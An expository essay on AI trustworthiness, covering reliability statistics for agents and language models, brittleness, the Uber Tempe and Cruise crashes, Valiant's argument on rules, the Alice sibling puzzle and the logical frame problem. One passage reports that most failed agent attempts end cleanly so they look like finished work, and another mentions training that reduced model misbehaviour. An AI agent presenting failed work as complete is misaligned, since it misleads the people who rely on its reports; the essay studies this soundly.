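# The Frame Problem, Missing Common Sense and the Trustworthiness of AI Systems

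## What it means to trust an AI system, and four ways it can fail

Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and events that adults assume in each other and seldom state, together with the ability to act on it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems need some of it outside the laboratory because no designer can foresee every situation a system will meet. A system may meet a case that its rules or training examples did not cover. It may misjudge what an action changes, a problem that logicians have studied since the 1960s as the frame problem. It may lack a plain fact about the world, or it may have the facts but misread what the person giving the instruction wants. Each of these failures affects when people have good reason to rely on the system.

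### Written rules and learned models

Researchers have pursued two ways of giving a machine knowledge. In a review of the book *Machines Like Us*, Kautz (2023) traces the division to the 1940s and says that the camp that wrote knowledge down as symbols dominated until 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a competition for recognising objects in images. In a symbolic program, people write general statements about some part of the world (axioms), add observations about the present situation, and let the program deduce what follows. For some methods of deduction, engineers can guarantee that every step is valid. But Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that the soundness of the conclusion still depends on the premises. For example, a program can validly deduce from "every table has rigid legs" and "this is a table" that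 this table has rigid legs, but the conclusion may be wrong because the first premise is false.

A neural network consists of many simple numerical units. Instead of writing rules for it, developers run a training procedure that adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A language model is a neural network that developers train on text to predict what comes next, then train further to answer questions and act. Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic and GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI are among the newest. What such a model has learned about tables and cups is spread across its connection strengths, so an engineer cannot simply open a file to check whether a given fact is there.

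An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools or a body, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the usual software agent as a model that chooses what to do, tools for acting on an environment, and a harness, the program that runs the two together. These agents often behave differently when they repeat a task. Some of the variation is deliberate, since language models normally pick their words with a little randomness. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They switched the randomness off wherever the model allowed it, but agents still succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others. Rounding differences in the arithmetic and the load on shared servers can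 cause this.

### What "trustworthy" means

Trust between people requires more than prediction. The philosopher Annette Baier held that to trust someone is to rely on that person's good will, and Russell Hardin held that it requires believing that the other person's interests include one's own. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025), which describes both accounts, concludes that if the right kind of motive is necessary, a machine is the wrong object for this sort of trust. In the engineering sense, which does not require good will, a system is trustworthy when there are good reasons to rely on it for a stated task in stated conditions.

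A definition of trustworthiness should include both the task and the conditions. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and Miller (2020) call a behaviour that the user counts on, whether explicit or tacit, a contract, and a model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A model that sorts medical samples may do well on samples like those in its training data and badly on samples whose features were rare there, although the contract looks unchanged. Capability alone is not quite enough to give people good reasons for trust, because an untested robot may happen to be capable before anyone has grounds for relying on it.

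*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) separates trust, which is a person's attitude, from reliance, which is a decision or action that takes the system's advice into account, and from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. People can trust a system for reasons unrelated to its trustworthiness. Jacovi and Miller give the example of users won over by a polished screen design. Well-funded projects can afford both a good interface and a good model, so the two often go together, but the interface does not make the predictions right, and trust based on it is unwarranted. They propose testing for this by measuring users' trust, making the system's predictions worse or better, and measuring trust again. If trust does not change, it was not based on the quality of the predictions.

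People can trust an agent's work when they shouldn't because it finished neatly. For *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and works on a database. A program compares the final records with the correct ones. Of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models, about 81% ended cleanly after the agent had used at least one tool for changing records. Someone who saw only the closing message and the activity log would have mistaken most of the failures for finished work.

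Average accuracy is a better guide than a neat ending, but it doesn't show how consistent a system is. If a system has a chance *p* of succeeding at a task, and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding *k* times in a row is *p* to the power *k*, which is about 0.36 when *p* is 0.95 and *k* is 20. Averages also combine tasks that a system always gets right with tasks that it always gets wrong. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times, and GPT-6 Astra and the Chinese model Kimi-K3 had similar averages, with 58.3% and 57.4% of attempts correct. Yet GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks on all 20 attempts and failed 147 on all 20, so its results varied on only 129. Kimi-K3 always passed 68 and always failed 31, so its results varied on 408. A business could find out which tasks to give GPT-6 Astra and keep the rest for its staff, but with Kimi-K3 it would have to guess the outcome on about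 four tasks in five.

That difference is one of reliability, meaning how dependably a system does its task across repeated runs and ordinary changes of conditions. The newest models do well on this but are not perfect. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 136 families of four closely related elementary questions, many of them about pictures, such as how many mugs have no steam rising from them. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly per try, and its estimated chance of getting all 16 answers in a family right (four tries at each question) averaged 92.4%. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 were 93.4% and 73.7%. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of several slightly older models had got wrong, so these results don't measure error rates in everyday use. People also made mistakes. Working without a calculator or other tools, they got 90.8% right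 on the original question from each family.

Trustworthiness requires more than reliability. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and adds safety, security, privacy and fairness. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a reliable agent can still pursue something the user did not intend, even if it behaves consistently, is unaffected by rephrased instructions and accurately estimates its own chances of success.

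A system with a mediocre average, however, may still be worth using. Jacovi and Miller imagine a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time overall but more often for some groups of applicants. A loan officer who knows which groups those are could reasonably use it for them. Whether a system is acceptable also depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work a person reviews, but unacceptable as an autonomous system. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of programming tasks in unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved more tasks at least once in five runs than GPT-6 Astra did (47 against 36), but GPT-6 Astra solved more on all five (15 against 9). A team that can inspect several attempts therefore has reason to prefer Claude Opus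 5.5, while a team that will use the first result should probably pick GPT-6 Astra.

### Assurance

When a system's failure could kill someone or ruin a company, people want more than a good record. Assurance means justifying a claim that the system will not cause certain harms, or will cause them only very rarely. Bloomfield and Rushby, whose background is in engineering safety-critical computer systems, suggest that "rarely" should mean something like "no more than once in a million demands". They welcome recent work on making AI more reliable but deny that it amounts to assurance.

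An agent whose error rate falls from 4% to 2% has become more reliable. For assurance, someone must also be able to justify the claim that the rate will stay at or below 2% in actual use, and that bound must be low enough for the harm in question. In conventional engineering, much of the justification comes from understanding how the system works inside, and engineers present the justification and its evidence in a document called an assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible at present for systems that learn from examples, and they prefer to surround the learned part with simpler components that monitor it and can intervene.

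### A robot clears a table

In a hypothetical example, an office manager tells a robot to clear the table in the meeting room before a two o'clock meeting. On the table are an open laptop, a full cup of coffee, some used napkins and a pile of unsigned contracts. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers call it a failure when a system departs from what people specified or simply expected, and call the cause a fault. The distinction is useful here because several things will go wrong, for different reasons.

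An AI system is brittle if its performance falls sharply when a case differs slightly from those its designers or training data covered. Suppose a robot's rules describe tables as flat tops on rigid legs, and it has to push past a folding table. Its plan does not account for the hinge, so one end of the table drops to the floor. A person would have noticed the hinge and pushed more gently. Systems that learn from examples can also be brittle, and a network trained on thousands of pictures of ordinary desks could make the same mistake.

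Now suppose that the legs hold, and the robot slides the table a metre towards the wall to reach the far side. Its internal record has the table in the new place but the laptop still in the old one, so the gripper closes on air. In logic, the frame problem is how the program can conclude that the lights are still on and the door is still open without a separate statement for each thing that a push leaves alone. The ramification problem is how it can work out the indirect effects of the push, such as the laptop moving with the table. One shortcut for the frame problem is a rule that anything the description of an action leaves out stays as it was. When the description of a push mentions only the table, that rule produces the laptop error.

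The robot tilts a full cup of coffee to fit it onto a crowded tray and spills it on the carpet, because nothing in its store of facts connects tilting a full cup with spilling. This failure comes from missing knowledge. That cause is less likely if a language model controls the robot, since such a model can usually explain spills when asked. The question then is whether the robot uses that knowledge when it moves the cup. Hector Levesque, who has worked on representing knowledge in computers since the early 1980s, argues in TechTarget's *The need for common sense in AI systems* that a system that can recite the right principles on request is not good enough unless those principles guide what it does.

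In the last case, the robot sweeps the napkins and the contracts into the bin. It handles everything correctly this time, and the table is bare, as the manager asked. But the manager wanted the room ready for a meeting to sign those contracts. The robot failed at goal inference, which means working out what a person wants from their words, their behaviour and the situation.

Fixing one of these mishaps does not prevent the others. Giving the robot a description of folding tables does not correct its record of where the laptop is. If the programmers make it update the recorded position of everything on the table whenever the table moves, the coffee still spills. A robot that has learned how liquids behave will carry the cup out upright but still throw away the contracts. One that is better at inferring goals, and so treats the contracts as the most precious thing in the room, can still drop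 them on the floor when a hinge gives way.

The line between these failures and missing knowledge is not sharp, since each error can be described as a missing fact about hinges, about things that rest on other things, or about unsigned contracts. One fair test is to supply the fact and see whether the error goes away. With the cup it might. With the laptop, the robot could know that objects on a table move with it and still fail to apply this when updating its record. The general fact that people keep unsigned contracts will mislead the robot on the day a deal collapses and the manager wants them gone. Brachman and Levesque (2022), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, similarly argue that no quantity of small pieces of commonsense knowledge adds up to a system that shows common sense. They offer this as an argument for a new research programme, and it leaves open how far more knowledge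 would help in practice.

Several of these faults can also contribute to a single accident. In 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which then dragged the pedestrian roughly 20 feet. According to TechTarget, the taxi failed to recognise that someone was still caught in its wheels. A body arriving from another car's collision is an unusual case, which suggests brittleness. The software may also have failed to infer that a person who disappears from view after an impact is still somewhere, and that anyone caught under the taxi moves with it, just as the laptop moves with the table. Or it may have lacked the knowledge that a person who has been hit can be trapped underneath. Bloomfield and Rushby note that Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, probably in part because of its poor initial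 response to the incident. Neither account establishes which faults were present, which an engineer would need to know before choosing a repair.

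## Brittleness outside the cases the designers foresaw

The word "brittle" comes from the study of materials, where glass shatters suddenly while copper bends before it breaks. In *Brittle System Analysis*, Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh extend the word to systems in general, where it describes a sudden, steep decline in performance. They contrast a brittle high-performance system with a less brittle, lower-performance one, so a brittle system can perform very well most of the time.

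A brittle program can make fewer errors overall than a less brittle one. Suppose one program for sorting invoices gets 99% of familiar invoices right but only 40% of those with a slightly unusual layout, while a second gets 85% and 80% right. The second makes many more errors on familiar invoices, but the first is more brittle because its accuracy drops sharply when the layout is unusual. If one invoice in twenty has an unusual layout, the first program is still right about 96% of the time overall, against about 85% for the second. A business that can tolerate a few mistakes should probably choose the first program, unless the unusual invoices happen to be the largest.

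Brittleness differs from random variation between runs. A brittle program may fail on the same odd invoice every time. To tell the two apart, a tester can run one case many times, change a detail that should not matter, run the new case many times, and compare the success rates. Differences among runs of the same case are random variation, while a large drop in the success rate after the change suggests brittleness.

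### Valiant's argument about programmed rules

Engineers in the 1980s were familiar with brittleness from expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. These programs failed on problems just outside their expertise, and Brachman and Levesque hold that systems trained on large amounts of data have the same weakness. Douglas Lenat blamed this brittleness on a lack of everyday knowledge and started a project called Cyc to write that knowledge down. Leslie Valiant, a Harvard computer scientist who won the 2010 Turing Award, attributed it instead to how rules behave together.

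Valiant (2013), in *Probably Approximately Correct*, calls knowledge "theoryful" if there is a good predictive theory for it and "theoryless" if there is not. The orbits of planets are theoryful, because someone who knows Newton's laws can predict them accurately. Success in a job interview is theoryless, because no equation guarantees it and nobody can say in advance which knowledge will be relevant. The distinction depends on who is making the decision, so gravity is theoryful for a physicist but theoryless for a bird, which copes with it anyway.

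1. Some domains are theoryless for the people programming a system, so they cannot derive the right behaviour from a compact set of laws.
2. They write many separate rules instead, and each one seems reasonable when they look at it alone.
3. When the program runs, the rules act together in combinations that nobody planned.
4. A programmed system in such a domain will therefore be brittle.

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. It quotes the passage about reasonable statements combining in unplanned ways, and treats the resulting brittleness as inevitable.

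The office robot from the earlier example shows how this can happen. One programmer adds a rule that paper with coffee on it is rubbish, which is true of napkins. Another adds a rule that a dripping cup should stand on paper, to protect the table. Both rules are sensible, but if the nearest paper is a contract, the robot puts the cup on it, then detects the coffee and throws the contract away. Programmers could catch this by looking at the two rules together, but 100 rules form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and nobody will think of most of those combinations.

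People often praised rule-based programs because an engineer could add or delete a rule without modifying the others. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (2013) points out that this claim conflates different ideas. In a deductive system, whether a rule is true does not depend on which other rules the program contains. If every rule is exactly true, valid deduction will never produce a false conclusion, however many rules it combines. But in a theoryless domain, rules are only usually true, and unplanned combinations become dangerous because one rule can keep producing the exceptions to another. For example, the rule "paper with coffee on it is rubbish" works in most offices, but it fails if another rule causes coffee cups to be put on contracts.

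"Inevitable" is too strong, though, because designers can restrict a program to a small domain, test the combinations that arise there, or make it stop and call a person when no rule clearly applies. Brachman and Levesque accept that brittleness may not be a critical problem for a program that only plays chess, since it deals only with a board and some pieces. But the argument does support the conclusion that, in a theoryless domain, checking rules one at a time does not give people good reason to trust the whole program.

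### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019).

The sensors worked. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software tracked her from then on, but it never recognised her as a pedestrian. The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of her from the car's own data:

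| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
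| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes several design rules that combined to produce this sequence. The software predicted an object's path from its typical goal and its past positions. It normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of moving along that lane, but it assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from the person's speed that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions, so each time it reclassified the woman, it lost the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. It also treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

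In emergencies, the software also held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over, because Uber's engineers were worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. That second began 1.2 seconds before impact. By the time it ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the engineers had not designed the car to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

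The brakes were good enough. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) away and travelling at just under 45 mph. It needed about 42 metres to stop, even with the software's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake, so a correct prediction at that point would have left it plenty of room.

This fits Valiant's argument well, because each rule had a plausible reason and the harm came from their combination. But the case was foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber's training prepared operators for such pedestrians, but the software's rules left out this danger.

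The human operator was supposed to cover such gaps, but she was streaming a television show on a phone and looking down from about six seconds until about one second before the crash. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing while impaired and weak state oversight. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking could not prevent a collision. Those changes fixed the known combination of rules but did not identify which other combinations could fail.

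### Whether learning escapes the argument

If the trouble lies in hand-written rules, perhaps a system should learn from examples instead. Valiant argues in his book that living things cope with a theoryless world by learning from it, and that computers can do the same. For example, banks have no theory of fraud, but learning algorithms find patterns in past card purchases that help catch it.

Learning also helps with combinations of facts. Valiant (2026), in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, considers the rule that if one person insults another, anyone who likes the victim will take revenge on the offender. A programmer may write this rule down because it sounds plausible, but a learned version must predict, with few mistakes, both when revenge occurs in the examples and when it does not. It will therefore need to include grounds for revenge other than insults.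 Learned systems can also combine facts that nobody paired for them. Most recent language models can tell whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine, presumably without training examples about Greek philosophers and coffee machines.

The limits appear in Valiant's own definition of successful learning, which he calls "probably approximately correct". A learner receives random examples and produces a rule. Given enough examples, the rule should have a probability of at least 1 − ε of being right on at least a fraction 1 − δ of new cases, for any small numbers δ and ε. The new cases must come from the same distribution as the examples, meaning that each kind of case is as common among the new cases as among the examples.

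In a 2013 review of the book in SIAM News, the computer scientist Ernest Davis illustrates this with a learner that works out what a mammal is from a sample of animals. If the sample contains no platypuses or echidnas, the learner may decide that mammals bear live young. That rule is approximately correct, since it fails only on those egg-laying species. If 99.9% of the mammals in the sample were platypuses and echidnas, the learner would probably decide that mammals lay eggs, which would also be approximately correct for that distribution.

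A system can therefore be highly accurate and still fail on every case of a rare kind. Suppose one traffic situation in 10,000 involves a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crosswalk. A random sample of 10,000 situations has about a 37% chance of containing none of these. A system that got all the crossings wrong could still be 99.99% accurate. Valiant writes in the book that one should not expect good generalisation at all if the world suddenly changes. Fraud is an example, since criminals keep inventing new kinds.

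In the 2026 paper Valiant applies a similar point to language models. Developers train and test these models on predicting text, which gives principled grounds for trusting them to produce smooth prose, but he sees no comparable grounds for trusting the content. One difficulty is that a conclusion about a new situation often depends on several learned rules. If two rules are each wrong in at most 10% of cases, a conclusion that needs both is wrong in at most 20%, so it is guaranteed to be right in at least 80%. With ten such rules there is no guarantee, although the conclusion may still often be right. Even the 80% guarantee holds only if the distribution of cases stays fairly stable, yet Valiant thinks reasoning matters most in novel situations, where experience of similar ones is lacking.

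He proposes recoding the text that models learn from so that it states explicitly who did what to whom, and he acknowledges that this needs experiments. A large model's training text contains far more combinations than any programmer could list, which should make the model less brittle than an expert system. But it still isn't safe to assume that the model will handle two cases alike because they look alike to a person.

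### The puzzle about Alice's brother

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, tested that assumption with a puzzle they named "Alice in Wonderland". The puzzle gives the numbers of Alice's brothers and sisters and asks how many sisters her brother has. If all the siblings share the same parents, the answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is also her brother's sister. The number of brothers is irrelevant. If Alice has three brothers and five sisters, for example, her brother has six sisters.

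Changing the numbers should make no difference to someone who has understood the puzzle. But GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was right nearly every time with one set of numbers and wrong nearly every time with another. The researchers ran each version 60 times. If the true success rate had been 50% for both, chance would typically have moved each result by only six or seven percentage points, so it cannot explain the gap. The gap remained when the researchers told the model to think carefully. On its own, GPT-4's average of 48% would have wrongly suggested that the model was guessing.

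To check whether the models were bad at arithmetic or confused about families, the researchers kept the same opening and asked easier questions, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. Models that had done very badly on the original puzzle did well on these, and most of the large swings disappeared. The total number of girls equals the answer to the original puzzle, so the models could evidently count Alice as a girl and add one, but they didn't do this reliably when the question was about her brother.

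Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a month after the puzzle became public. It solved the original almost every time, even when Bob replaced Alice, but did much worse on a closely related puzzle that featured both Alice and Bob and was unpublished at the time. The researchers suspect that the original had leaked into Claude's training data. To test whether leakage could have this effect, they trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original. It went from almost no correct answers to nearly all correct on most versions, but still did poorly on the puzzle with both names. The experiment shows that leakage could produce this pattern, but doesn't prove that it did in Claude's case.

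Models trained to reason at length before answering did better on average, but many remained brittle. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 58.8% on a version of the puzzle about friends instead of siblings. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 94.3% and 0.3% on the same two tests. Scores for OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied little between versions of the puzzle and averaged above 70%, though the researchers could not rule out that similar puzzles had been in the training data. They also acknowledged that their variations were not very diverse. The results show that a model can be brittle despite high scores on much harder tests, but not how common this is across other kinds of problem.

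Nezhurina and colleagues tested no models newer than the generation of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Success on the original puzzle would now prove little, because it has been public since 2024. The closest evidence on current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, where GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 did far better than the models of 2024 did on the Alice puzzles. *Humanity's First Exam* estimates their chances of getting all 16 answers in a family of related questions right at 92.4% and 73.7%, respectively. If their errors had fallen at random across questions, those chances would have been about 70% and 34%, so the errors were concentrated in particular questions or families. That may reflect brittleness, or some questions may simply be harder. Telling these apart would require variations that keep the difficulty the same, as the Alice puzzles do.

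### Rules, cases and reasons

Training Llama on the puzzle improved its answers to that puzzle but did little for a closely related one. Developers face the same problem when they teach a model how to behave, since users will put it in situations that no list of rules or examples covers. One response is to teach the model the reasons behind the rules. For example, a robot that only has the rule "never throw away contracts" has no guidance about a passport application. If it also learns that people keep papers they will need later, and that some are hard to replace, it has reason to keep both documents.

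Anthropic moved in this direction in January 2026 with *Claude's new constitution*, which it uses in training. An earlier version listed standalone principles, while the new one explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. This mixture seems sensible because reasons can extend to cases nobody foresaw, but a model may also reason its way to a bad conclusion. People can more easily check whether an action breaks a firm rule.

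*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports some evidence that reasons do generalise better. In experiments on older Claude models, training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did training on stories in which AI systems behave well. Training directly on cases resembling the test improved the model's score on that test but not its results on separate audits, much as Llama had learned one puzzle without learning a related one. Because the comparison was with training on similar cases, the results support reasons over cases more strongly than reasons over rules. The advice and the stories may also have helped for some reason other than the explanations in them.

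More recent evidence from the same company is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December 2026 plan for Anthropic's research into what happens inside its models, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey added that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Teaching reasons may well work better than teaching cases, but developers who do this still need to test the model in situations unlike those in its training.

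## The frame problem in logic

A program can also fail in a case its designers foresaw, because it cannot infer what an action leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, named this difficulty the frame problem. They wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a plan would achieve its goal. People would have an unusually good reason to trust such a program's plans, since they could check every step of the proof. But the proof needs premises about everything the plan depends on, including the things nobody expects to change.

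### Situations, actions and fluents

Their language, the situation calculus, describes a changing world as a series of situations, each of which is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can write down a complete state, so the program works with a few facts about each situation. A fluent is a fact that can change over time, such as the colour of a block or whether a door is open. An action leads from one situation to another. In the notation of later textbooks, S0 is the starting situation and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s.

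McCarthy and Hayes tried the language on a plan to telephone someone by looking up the number and then dialling it. They assumed that the caller had a telephone and a phone book, that the book listed the number, and that the other person was at home. They also added rules for what looking up and dialling achieve. But they could not prove that the plan would work, because no premise implied that the caller would still have the telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person would still be at home. They repaired the proof by writing both facts into the rule for looking up numbers, and admitted that this was "quite ad hoc".

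The repair may not even be true. Schubert (1990) remarks in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* that the other person may go out while the caller is turning the pages.

### Painting and moving a block

A simpler example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, by Murray Shanahan. It has two rules about effects:

- After paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
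- After move(x, p), object x is at position p.

Block A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would expect a blue block in the garden, but a program using the rules can deduce only that the block is in the garden, and nothing about its final colour.

A conclusion follows deductively only if it is true in every possible world where the premises are true. Logicians call each of these worlds a model. In one model of the two rules, moving an object always turns it green. This is absurd, but it is consistent with both rules, since the block is blue just after the painting and in the garden just after the move. Unless another premise rules out this model, it does not follow that the block is still blue after the move.

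The obvious remedy is to add premises stating what each action does not change, which researchers call frame axioms. The example needs one axiom stating that moving an object does not change its colour, and another stating that painting an object does not change its position. With these, the program can deduce everything it should.

Larger programs need many more frame axioms. Two actions and two properties form four pairs, two of which are effects, leaving two frame axioms. With 100 actions and 200 properties there are 20,000 pairs, and if each action changes two properties, the remaining 19,800 each need an axiom. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, arrive at about twice as many, because a program needs axioms stating that false facts stay false as well as that true facts stay true. Adding one more action means writing nearly 200 more axioms, almost all of them as obvious as the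 fact that opening a door does not change the color of the furniture. Engineers who write formal specifications for software have a similar burden. Someone who has to write 20,000 such statements will probably miss a few, and a proof that needs a missing one will fail for no visible reason.

### The law of inertia

People manage without such a list by assuming that an action does not change a given property unless there is evidence that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this default assumption the common-sense law of inertia. One general law of this kind could replace all 19,800 axioms, but someone would first have to express it in logic.

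Classical logic cannot express the default assumption that things stay the same unless there is reason to think otherwise, because it is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Suppose a program has deduced that a blue block stays blue when someone moves it to the garden. The programmer then remembers an open tub of red paint at that spot and adds the premise that anything put there comes out red. The old deduction is still valid because all its premises are still present, so the program can now deduce that the block is both blue and red. If the premises also include a rule that a block has only one colour, this is a contradiction, from which classical logic permits any conclusion. The programmer could have written "moving leaves colour alone, except into a tub of paint" at the start, but wet brushes, bleach and heavy rain need exceptions too, and nobody knows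 what a complete list would include.

McCarthy and Hayes had already suggested letting a program conclude what "normally" happens, though they warned that their ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless". By 1980 researchers had developed several nonmonotonic logics, in which a program can draw a conclusion by default and withdraw it later. For example, a student who usually meets an adviser on Thursdays may assume they will meet next Thursday, then drop the assumption if they learn that the adviser will be away.

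McCarthy's own method was circumscription. It uses a single axiom about persistence, that a fact true before an action is still true afterwards unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that action. A model is minimal if no other model's set of abnormalities is a proper subset of its own, and a conclusion follows if it is true in all the minimal models. This rules out the world in which moving turns things green, because the loss of the blue colour during the move is an abnormality that the premises do not require.

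The method did not work for a world of blocks that a robot could move and paint, though McCarthy had hoped it would. Lifschitz recounts the failure in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*. A much smaller example was enough to show the fault.

### The Yale shooting problem

In 1986 Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, wrote four premises about a gun and a person, whom later accounts call Fred:

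1. Fred is alive at the start.
2. The gun is loaded after someone loads it.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting it leaves Fred dead, and this is an abnormality in Fred's being alive.
4. A fact that is true before an action, and is not abnormal with respect to it, is true afterwards.

Someone loads the gun, waits and then shoots Fred. The premises give waiting no effect, because Hanks and McDermott meant it as a period in which nothing of interest happens. The program must infer whether Fred is dead.

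Reasoning forwards in time gives the expected answer. After the gun is loaded, Fred is still alive, because loading it does not hurt him. Nothing makes waiting abnormal, so he stays alive and the gun stays loaded. The shot then kills him, which is the only abnormality in the story.

But the program may also reason backwards from the end. It assumes by default that Fred is still alive after the shot. By the third premise, the gun cannot have been loaded when someone fired it. It was loaded before the wait, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. This is also an abnormality, and again it is the only one.

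| | Intended model | Unwanted model |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Fred alive | Fred alive |
| After loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun unloaded |
| After shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| The one abnormality | The shot ends Fred's life | The wait unloads the gun |

Every model must contain at least one abnormality. If every fact persisted, the gun would still be loaded when someone fired it, and the third premise would make the shot abnormal. The two models have one abnormality each, and these differ, so neither model's set of abnormalities is a proper subset of the other's, and both models are minimal. Since a conclusion must be true in all minimal models, the program can deduce only that Fred is either alive or dead.

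Hanks and McDermott found the same pair of outcomes when they rewrote the premises in two other nonmonotonic logics, so the fault was not peculiar to circumscription. They noticed that the intended model is the one in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, a criterion they credited to Yoav Shoham. It gives the right answer for Fred, but it does not work in every case. They pointed out that if several years pass between the loading and the shot, it is reasonable to suppose that the gun is no longer loaded. The criterion can also mislead a program that is explaining the past. If someone waits twice before shooting and Fred survives, the criterion implies that the gun became unloaded during the second wait, although the first is just as likely.

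Their deeper complaint was that the logic fell short of what researchers had hoped for, which was one simple, general addition to classical logic that would yield sensible defaults in any subject. Instead, researchers had a special criterion for each problem, which they chose because they already knew the answer they wanted. As with the rules in Valiant's argument, each of the four premises looks reasonable alone, and the fault became visible only when someone worked out what followed from all four together.

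### Asking what could have caused a change

Some researchers responded by abandoning defaults and returning to classical logic. Building on a proposal by Andrew Haas, Schubert replaced frame axioms, which list what each action leaves unchanged, with axioms that list every action that could have caused each kind of change. He called these explanation-closure axioms. In his example, a robot stops holding an object only if it puts the object down or drops it. A robot that has just walked across the room has done neither, so it must still be holding the object. Far fewer of these axioms are needed than frame axioms, because only a handful of actions can change a given fluent.

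This method also avoids some unjustified conclusions. Suppose a robot drops a cup, and its program has a rule that fragile things break when dropped but no information about whether this cup is fragile. Circumscription prefers the model with less change, so the program concludes that the cup did not break and therefore was not fragile, although it has no evidence for either conclusion. Schubert shows that with explanation closure, the program cannot conclude either that the cup broke or that it did not, which is the right result given the information it has.

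Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, turned the idea into a recipe. For each fluent F, the programmer collects all the conditions under which an action makes F true and calls them P, then collects all the conditions under which an action makes F false and calls them N. The result is a single successor state axiom:

F(x, do(a, s)) ≡ P(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬N(x, a, s))

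The symbol ≡ means "exactly when", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". In words, F is true of x after action a exactly when a made it true, or it was already true and a did not make it false. The second half replaces the frame axioms. If an action appears in neither P nor N, it leaves F unchanged.

For the colour of the block, the axiom becomes

Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) ≡ a = paint(x, c) ∨ (Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d (a = paint(x, d) ∧ d ≠ c))

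where ∃d means "there is some colour d such that". An object has colour c after an action exactly when the action was painting it c, or it already had colour c and the action was not painting it some other colour.

The program can now follow the block.

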